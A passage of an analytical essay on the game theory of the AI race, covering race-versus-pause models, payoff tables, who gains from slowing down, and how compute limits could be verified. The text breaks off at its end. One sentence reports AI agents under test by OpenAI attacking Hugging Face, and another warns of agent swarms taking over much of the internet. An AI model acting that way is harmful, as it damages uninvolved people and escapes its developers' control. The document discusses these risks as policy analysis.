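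Teams choose only once in this model, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race that unfolds over time, in which a team that waits can learn more before it uses a risky technology. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a team, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. The team can launch now with a 40% chance of disaster or in a year with a 20% chance. Launching now is worth 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.8 if the team is still first, so it should wait only if its rival has less than a 25% chance of launching in the meantime. If the rival's launch would carry a 40% chance of disaster, and its safe victory were worth 0.5 to the team, that threshold would rise to 40%. So even a team that expects to learn a lot by waiting may launch early if it thinks its rival is likely enough to launch first.

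Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined how teams invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they know little about one another's. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite that work as showing that changes in what rivals know can promote cooperation. Armstrong's result about information, which concerns teams that make a single choice and cannot respond to what they learn about each other, is therefore not a general argument for secrecy.

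When one state is more capable than another, their incentives can also differ. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. A state that is far ahead may pause because it is likely to win anyway, but its pause gives the state behind a chance to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage, or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The model has four combinations of stable outcomes, and in only one of them is a race by both states the sole stable outcome.

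### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) contains perhaps the simplest model in which racing is the dominant strategy. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important work. In the model, two countries compete, and each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus k times its rival's, where k measures the rivalry between them. Alignment work, which aims to make AI do what people intend, slows capability growth. A country that slows down for safety therefore loses ground whatever the other does.

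Racing is dominant here by construction, because the payoff has no term for disaster. But dominance alone does not make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 3 if it races and 2 if it puts safety first.

| | Payoff if k = 0.5 | Payoff if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The country races alone | 2 | 0 |
| Both put safety first | 1 | −1 |
| Both race | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| The country puts safety first alone | 0.5 | −2.5 |

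If k is 0.5, both countries do better in a race than under mutual restraint, so the game is Deadlock. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if k is above 1, meaning each country minds its rival's progress more than it values its own, or if some danger missing from the formula makes a race worse for both than restraint.

Catalini and colleagues describe such a danger, misaligned AI, but treat it as a future threat that matters less than the immediate threat of falling behind. Their argument has a gap, because a danger large enough to make both countries prefer mutual restraint may also be large enough to deter either of them from racing alone.

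*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accounts for the risk of catastrophe and still concludes that rivals race, because a catastrophe would harm every player the same amount no matter who caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Suppose the first country to launch gains 10, and a launch by either country carries a 20% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. If its rival is about to launch, a country expects −10 from going first and −20 from going second, so it launches despite the expected loss.

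The expected loss of 20 cancels out only because the rival would create the same danger anyway. If the rival held back, the country would get 0 by holding back too and −10 by launching. Racing is therefore the best response to a rival that races, but it is not dominant.

The same distinction applies to the claim that "if we don't build it, they will", which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes as the usual answer to calls for a halt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the view that a country should race, and one is that some other country is racing or likely to. That assumption would be unnecessary if racing were dominant. Many people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma may be describing an assurance game in which they expect the other side to race.

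### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman agree with those who favour racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. But they argue that these premises make racing dangerous even for the winner. A nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was complete, because superintelligence could destroy that rival's ability to retaliate. The winner might lose control of a system more powerful than any army. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the state had raced to protect.

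Secrecy only partly protects against the first of these dangers. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up and the racing state gains no lead, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack. A state faces this dilemma whether it races alone or against others, so the dilemma lowers the temptation payoff, on which dominance depends.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table matches these values only if the column player's payoff is read first.) Given these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. The threshold is low because the gap between 10 and 2 is large, and the paper assumes that gap rather than estimating it.

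In another example, with a much narrower margin, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk. If the United States put China's chance below 10%, it would do better to hold back.

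This example counts only survival. Suppose survival is worth 1 to a state and supremacy would add 0.2. Racing alone with a 90% chance of success is then worth 1.08, compared with 1 if both states hold back. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing, as long as supremacy adds more than about 0.11. The trust dilemma therefore arises only among states that seek security more than dominance. Katzke and Futerman make that assumption explicitly, because they are testing an argument for racing based on self-protection. Their conclusion does not extend to a government or company that wants to win for its own sake.

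Immediate rewards can also make racing look dominant when it isn't. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, unsafe development earned more points in every round, whatever the other player chose. But over the whole race, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each. Against such a player, a rival who always chose unsafe development would win the full prize of 100 points and could expect about 22 more from the separate rounds, but might lose everything to a setback. The expected total exceeds 59 points only if the risk of a setback is below about 51%. Constant racing was therefore the better choice against a safe rival when the maximum risk was 10%, but not when it was 60% or 90%.

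### Dominance over part of the range

In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risks. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and whichever does so first receives more than the other. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Dasdan summarises the model as a prisoner's dilemma for only part of the parameter range and an assurance game elsewhere.

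A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the game changes. The first country to develop AGI gets 10 and the other gets 4. If they go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the winner has accelerated, its less careful work causes an expected loss for both countries.

| Cost to each country | Both keep to baseline | Accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Keeps to baseline alone | Game |
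|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8 | 2 | 1.2 | Assurance game |
| 10 | 7 | 0.8 | −3 | −2.8 | Restraint is dominant |

Acceleration is dominant as long as the harm from a carelessly built AGI is below 2.25, and restraint is dominant once it exceeds 9. The range between these thresholds is wide because the danger deters a country much less when its rival is already accelerating. Accelerating raises the chance of a carelessly built AGI from zero to 80% if the rival is cautious, but only from 80% to 100% if the rival is accelerating too.

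Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly develop AGI, so neither country in their model can choose to prevent it. The model therefore compares a fast race with a more careful one and is of little use for assessing a pause. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds accumulating shared dangers to a race model and suggests that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation to keep AGI from spreading.

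### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level safety research has reached. The hazard, which is the disaster's likelihood per unit of time, depends on how far that firm has gone beyond this boundary. Pacing along the boundary means both firms advance at speed g.

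The result depends on four other quantities:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own capability rises.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability rises. It is smaller than α.
- r is the rate at which the firms discount future profits.
- The effective hazard is a single constant hazard that would make endless joint racing from the boundary exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

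If both firms race, each one's profit grows at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace, it grows at only g(α − β). Joint pacing therefore gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β) in return for avoiding the hazard, so it is at least as good as joint racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its capability grows more slowly while its rival's grows as fast as before, so it loses growth at the rate (1 − g)α. Racing at all times remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds this higher rate.

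Suppose α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Per unit of a firm's initial profit, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard).

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
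| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so for the firms the game resembles Deadlock more than a prisoner's dilemma. Either firm can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so neither would accept permanent pacing. These equilibria assume that firms respond only to their current positions. If firms can respond to the whole history of the race, racing is guaranteed to be the only outcome when they discount the future heavily enough. At the same hazard, an r above 4.7 is enough.

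At 0.9, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the profit of a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start. The same slowdown would be profitable if the rival responded by pacing once it caught up. At 1.2, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

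When the hazard is 0.9 everywhere beyond the boundary, the outcome depends on whether firms can respond to each other. If each firm must choose once and for all between racing and pacing, it gets 0.42 by racing alone, 0.40 if both pace, 0.34 if both race and 0.26 by pacing alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both do better if both pace than if both race. With the same profits and the same danger, firms that see each other's moves can sustain pacing, because a firm that starts to race soon faces a racing rival.

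Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and the hazard beyond the boundary stayed at 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. The effect is weaker if the hazard increases in proportion to the distance from the boundary, and racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capability can.

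If capability is already far beyond the boundary, the leading firm may race even where both firms would pace if they started at the boundary. In this model, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety research to catch up would give up growth without quickly removing the danger. An agreement that appeals to both firms today may therefore no longer do so if they delay.

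### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI firms use models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far a firm has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it, and a firm sees only what its rival has deployed. A firm that starts to race in secret can build a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival finds out. It then keeps that lead, because the rival can race at the same speed but no faster.

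The table continues the example with a constant hazard of 0.9. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Lag | Value of racing in secret | Value of continuing to pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing is an equilibrium only up to a lag of about 0.61. With a longer lag, a firm gains more from a secret lead than from keeping the agreement, even though its rival will eventually respond and both firms will face the danger of a race. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, so earlier disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee that the firms will choose it.

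The lag matters only when the effective hazard in the example is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, however open the firms are. At 1 or higher, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, because a firm would not want to race against a pacing rival even if it could do so unseen.

This result differs from Armstrong's because the firms use what they learn about rivals differently. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose how much safety to give up, with no chance to react later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to the slower pace, and can speed up if it has not. Information about capability can thus encourage teams to give up safety in a final push to win, while information about conduct helps sustain restraint. In practice, the same disclosure may provide both kinds of information.

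### What developers believe about risk and rivals

Racing is most likely to be dominant for a developer that believes its own racing adds little danger, that a lead is valuable even over restrained rivals, and that those rivals could not respond in time. It may hold the first belief because it thinks the technology is fairly safe, or because it expects someone else to build it just as carelessly, though that expectation makes racing the best response only to a rival that races.

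These beliefs can change as the technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and that face no further danger once both have stopped. In one set of illustrative parameters, further development raises profits at a proportional rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at a technology level of about 1.9. Two level firms have reason to continue until about 3.5, where the hazard also reaches 0.8. Beyond that point, each prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. Even if a developer is right that racing benefits it today, it could therefore be wrong to assume that this will always be so.

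Trust matters most once both firms would prefer to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh model this case by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The three cases can have the same danger and profits and differ only in the firms' beliefs about each other.

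At intermediate levels of trust, an improvement in monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, because a firm that can quickly learn that its rival has stopped takes less risk by waiting for the rival to go first. A larger improvement restores the equilibrium, because a firm that stops first then knows that its rival will see this and follow almost immediately.

It is hard to tell from public statements what developers believe. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh take these answers to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a player in a prisoner's dilemma could give the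 same answers, since it also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. To distinguish the two cases, an interviewer would have to ask whether a company would keep to a pause if it knew that its rivals were doing so and that nobody would catch it cheating.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as harmful, which would make mutual restraint easier to sustain. They cite open letters from researchers and opinion polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This evidence is mostly about the public and scientists. Their concern would change the game only if the people who set the pace of development came to share it, or if voters and employees made racing less rewarding for those people.

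One firm that underestimates the hazard may be enough to start a race. Suppose the true hazard is 0.9 for the two firms with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Firm B estimates it correctly, but firm A believes it is 0.3. A expects 0.43 from joint racing and 0.40 from joint pacing, so it races whatever B does. B would rather they both paced, but it knows A's view and expects 0.34 from racing and only 0.26 from pacing alone. Both firms race, although both would have been better off if they had paced together. Even if A later corrected its estimate, B might continue to race until it learned that A had changed its mind.

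## Would every AI developer be better off if all slowed down?

Even if racing is dominant, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if it is also Pareto-inefficient, meaning that every developer would do better if all held back. This condition is often hardest to meet for the developer most likely to win. If that developer expects more from a race than from restraint, it has no reason to want an agreement, even if others could enforce it well.

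### What the likely winner gives up

Suppose two AI developers are racing for a prize worth 100. The leader has an 80% chance of winning and its only rival has a 20% chance, but a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both slow down, they split the prize equally and the chance of disaster is 5%, so slowing down is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 to each. If they race and the chance of disaster is d, the leader can expect 80 × (1 − d), so it is better off if both slow down only when d is above about 41%. The rival can expect at most 20 from a race, so it is better off if both slow down, whatever the value of d.

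The 41% figure is based on the assumption that a disaster is no worse than losing the race. The table shows how dangerous a race must be for the leader to prefer restraint, depending on how bad the leader thinks a disaster would be.

| Value of a disaster to the leader | If restraint means an equal split | If restraint preserves the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 5% |
| −100 | 21% | 5% |
| −1,000 | 8% | 5% |

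In the last column, the leader and its rival both slow down, and the leader keeps its 80% chance of the whole prize. Both then prefer restraint whenever it is less dangerous than racing.

Terms between these two extremes can also work. If a race carries a 20% chance of disaster and a disaster counts as 0, the leader expects 64 from racing and the rival expects 16. Both gain from restraint if the leader gets between about 67 and 83 of the prize. An equal split is outside that range, so whether everyone benefits from restraint depends on its terms as well as on the danger. Military supremacy may be harder than money to divide in such proportions.

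A pause that preserves the leader's lead gives the rival more reason than the leader to break it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged and removes the risk of catastrophe, so both states always prefer it to a mutual race. But with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, a state with an 80% chance of winning keeps to the pause if the harm from losing control would exceed about 4% of the value of a safe win. The state with a 20% chance keeps to it only if that harm would exceed three times the value of a safe win.

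### Why even a likely winner might lose

Dasdan accepts that a developer who expects to win might rationally prefer the race, but gives three reasons to think even this developer would be better off with restraint.

The danger reaches everyone, since a developer that wins by rushing could lose control of its system as easily as any other. The example already includes this risk, because the leader also loses its prize in a disaster. The danger must therefore exceed the leader's threshold before it is reason enough for the leader to prefer that all slow down.

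Nobody knows in advance who will win. If the two developers have equal chances, a race is worth 50 × (1 − d) to each, and both prefer an equal split once d exceeds 5%. But their beliefs about their chances matter more than their true chances. If each is 80% sure of winning, at least one is wrong, but both will refuse an equal split unless d exceeds 41%.

A lead may also not last, because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover the technology. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release of a strong reasoning model in early 2025 suggested that capabilities spread quickly. If the loser had an even chance of catching up and taking half the prize, a race would be worth 65 × (1 − d) to the leader, and the threshold would fall from 41% to 27%. But a lead may be decisive before rivals can catch up. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country with powerful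 AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Dasdan's defence rests on two empirical claims: that catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh the gains from winning, and that the racers take it into account. Dasdan estimates neither the probabilities nor the payoffs, and calls the second claim "more tenuous". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", which gives some reason for that doubt. A government that thinks this way puts a high value on winning, though we can't tell from one line of a speech how it weighs the danger.

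As act65 (2025) points out in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, the prize has this effect if the people deciding whether to race believe in it, even if it isn't real. Evidence that racers tend to lose control of what they build could change that belief. Even then, the people in charge may not act in their country's long-term interest. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, which favours short-term decisions.

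### Estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists several, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put his estimate above 10% within ten years.

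Public polls measure concern more than probability. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatens humanity's future. In a poll the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

All of the expert estimates that give a single figure or range are below 41%, so they would not persuade a leader that had to accept an equal split and saw a disaster as no worse than defeat. They would usually persuade a leader that saw a disaster as ten times as bad as winning is good, because its threshold is only 8%.

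But the estimates are mostly of the overall danger of AI, and the comparison requires separate figures for a race and for restraint. If restraint lowered the danger only from 20% to 15%, a leader that valued a disaster at −100 would do better by racing, with an expected value of 44 compared with 27.5 from an equal split.

A developer may also think that the danger depends on who wins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on the choices of those who build AI and is not fixed. A leading developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals may therefore see its own victory as the safest outcome. Amodei still wants AI companies to slow down, though he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

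### The case against slowing down

Slowing down also harms people who die of diseases that AI might have cured sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For someone who has 40 years left and would live 1,400 with safe superintelligence, launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97%.

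That figure compares launching superintelligence with never having it, whereas a slowdown only postpones it. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If launching now carries a 20% chance of disaster, waiting a year gives people alive today a better chance of benefiting as long as it cuts the danger below about 19.4%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while safety research is progressing quickly, but not once another year would add little safety. For many settings, Bostrom concludes that it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Rivals would still have to trust one another during that pause, because it would come when they were closest to the rewards of deployment.

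Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he warns in the online post of the paper that it leaves out other important factors. Not all existing people would accept the gamble for themselves. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

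Waiting can also be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes between the risk from further development, which stops during a pause, and the risk from existing systems, which continues. Suppose existing systems carry a 0.1% chance of disaster each month and the development still ahead carries a 10% chance. If a month of research lowers the later risk to 9.8%, waiting reduces the overall risk. If it lowers the later risk only to 9.95%, the reduction is smaller than the risk added by another month of waiting, so the delay makes disaster more likely. This assumes that the developer later resumes at its old pace, but it may go faster because computing power will have grown during the pause.

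Others think the danger is overstated, or at least further away. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can accept the first claim and still doubt the speed. If racing carried a 6% chance of disaster and restraint a 5% chance, the leader in the example would prefer restraint only if it kept more than 79 of its expected 80.

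In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They see the main gap in society's resilience, its ability to withstand harm from AI, and criticise those who focus on slowing capabilities, though they accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. If they are right, a short lead is worth less than the racers believe, but a slowdown may also prevent less harm than its supporters expect. Their argument therefore weakens the motives both to race and to stop racing, and does not show which is stronger.

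A slowdown might also protect the companies that are already ahead. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. Trent says the word "frontier" here functions like a moat. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

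These suspicions follow from the terms that make restraint attractive to a leader. A leader that keeps its position gives up little, and for the same reason the companies behind it may gain little. Suppose a third company would have a 5% chance of winning a race, but the agreement shuts out newcomers. That company would get nothing from restraint, so it would prefer to race unless it feared a disaster much more than losing. If that company counts as a player, this form of restraint doesn't make everyone better off. But the leader's self-interest doesn't show that the danger is invented, since the same agreement could protect both its profits and the public.

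### When the harm falls on people outside the race

Most people affected by AI are not racing to build it. act65 adds humanity as a third party to the usual payoff table and ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Each racer's rank | Humanity's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| One races alone | 4 for the one that races, 1 for the other | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

Here the racers and everyone else agree that mutual restraint is better than a mutual race. If the two racers preferred the mutual race, they would be playing Deadlock and would have no common interest in stopping, although the race would still be the worst outcome for humanity. The harm would then be an ordinary externality, like a factory's pollution of a river. Neither racer would want an agreement to stop, so someone acting for the people harmed would have to regulate the racers or make them pay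 for the damage.

A developer that races may also suffer some of the harm but consider only its own losses. Suppose a launch earns one of two companies 30, while a disaster would cost each company 100 and everyone else 1,000 in total. The table shows the highest risk of disaster at which the launch is still worthwhile.

| Whose gains and losses count | Gain from the launch | Loss in a disaster | Highest acceptable risk |
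|---|---|---|---|
| The launching company | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Both companies | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Everyone, if outsiders gain nothing | 30 | 1,200 | 2.5% |
| Everyone, if outsiders gain 500 | 530 | 1,200 | 44% |

The step from the first row to the second matches a result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. With two players, ruin does twice the harm that each one counts, so both deploy too early even if they take their own ruin seriously. An agreement between them could correct that error but would still ignore the 1,000 that outsiders stand to lose. The last row shows that outsiders who expect large benefits may want more speed than the companies do. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

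Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they cared about society's losses as well as their own. Their hazard condition is based only on firms' profits, so it shows when restraint benefits the firms, which may be long after it would benefit the public.

Whether an AI accident harms the racers themselves depends on the kind of accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that had no part in the test. Amodei warns that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, most of which would presumably fall on people other than the developers. For dangers to public safety, he proposes rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He thinks stricter measures may be necessary if AI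 comes to threaten humanity as a whole. Only a threat of that kind clearly gives the racers a shared reason to stop. National rules also leave out people abroad, so racing governments can impose the same externality on one another's citizens.

An agreement to slow down can also benefit the competing companies but harm their customers, as universal restraint did in the model of working hours. Dasdan suggests that even without a catastrophe, AI companies might waste money on duplicated research, bidding wars for staff and data centres that better algorithms make obsolete. But customers may get better and cheaper products from the competition. Suppose two companies earn 10 each in a race while their customers gain 60. If both slow down, the companies earn 15 each and the customers gain 30. Both companies would sign because they earn more, although the combined benefit to companies and customers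 falls from 80 to 60. The slowdown benefits society only if it also prevents expected harm worth more than 20, and the companies' willingness to sign is no evidence that it does.

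## Can a slowdown in AI development be verified and enforced?

Even when all developers would gain from a slowdown, each has reason to keep racing if it can do so undetected. An agreement therefore needs something inspectors can observe, and a response to violations that comes before a secret lead becomes decisive. For AI, computing power is the easiest thing to observe, because frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips.

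### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors have to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and they have to find undeclared ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites.

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. Only a few companies make the best chips, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how inspectors could trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026 as a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement. The plan's designers estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips.

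Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for AI chips. The largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and home computers, which no government could organise in secret.

Electricity use is a weaker clue. Dasdan points out that a large power bill could equally come from cryptocurrency mining or ordinary cloud services.

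Inspectors in a declared data centre must be able to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. The chips in a training run constantly exchange large updates, while a customer's question and answer are only text. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore treats fast connections between chips as something to check. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes per second, a one-terabyte update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. Training methods that exchange updates less often could partly get round this limit.

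Inspectors could also record a data centre's computations and repeat a random sample of them. If they repeat one in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching an operator that runs 1,000 forbidden computations, and a 99% chance of catching one that runs 5,000. But whoever repeats the computations may learn how the model works, which is another instance of the transparency–security trade-off. Cryptographic proofs could show that a computation followed the rules without revealing its details, but producing them still takes far more computing than the original computation.

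Algorithms and finished models leave much less to inspect. A researcher can carry a better algorithm in their head, and a trillion-parameter model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit on a portable drive.

Outsiders also struggle to see how capable a company's internal models are. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI published in November to calculate that the company's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. The public learned of the change about nine months after it began. OpenAI had broken no agreement, but the delay shows how long faster progress can go unnoticed when outsiders have no right to inspect a company's models.

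A limit on loss would not be enough either. Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Developers could also cheat on the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they would have to read the company's algorithms and training data. Direct tests of ability are also becoming less reliable, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

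### Is AI harder to control than earlier weapons?

Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI as less favourable for coordination on most of them. The ratings are one author's judgements.

| | Chemical and biological | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Motive | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
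| Separable from civilian use? | Partly | Partly | No |
| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are observable | Software is hard to observe, large-scale computing partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |
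| Time to agree | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

Chemical and biological weapons share a column, but the most useful comparison is between the two. International inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared chemical weapons stockpile had been destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. A biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like any other laboratory, whereas a frontier data centre is hard to hide. Large-scale AI training is therefore easier to verify than biological weapons but harder than nuclear weapons.

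Dasdan considers the overlap between military and civilian AI the most important barrier. Katzke and Futerman argue the opposite about superintelligence, saying that a project to build it would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. The two claims concern different limits. Inspectors would have to distinguish between uses of a model to enforce a ban on military uses, but not to enforce a cap on training stronger models. A cap would also leave existing models in use, so "None" is too strict an entry for substitutes. But Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024, and companies now use much of the same research and equipment to improve general-purpose products and pursue superintelligence, so a cap would still hurt them commercially.

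The time available may also matter less than the table suggests. States banned nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967, before anyone had put one there, but they gave up little by doing so because they already had missiles on the ground.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American defence think tank, argues that counting and capping AI like a weapon is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a good objection to counting models, but it does not rule out limits on chips and chip factories, since inspectors can count the chips and visit the factories.

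### The agreement clock

Even good inspections may not hold an agreement together for long. Gan models a 36-month pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Each may advance in secret, and the other can respond by restarting its own programme. The argument has four steps:

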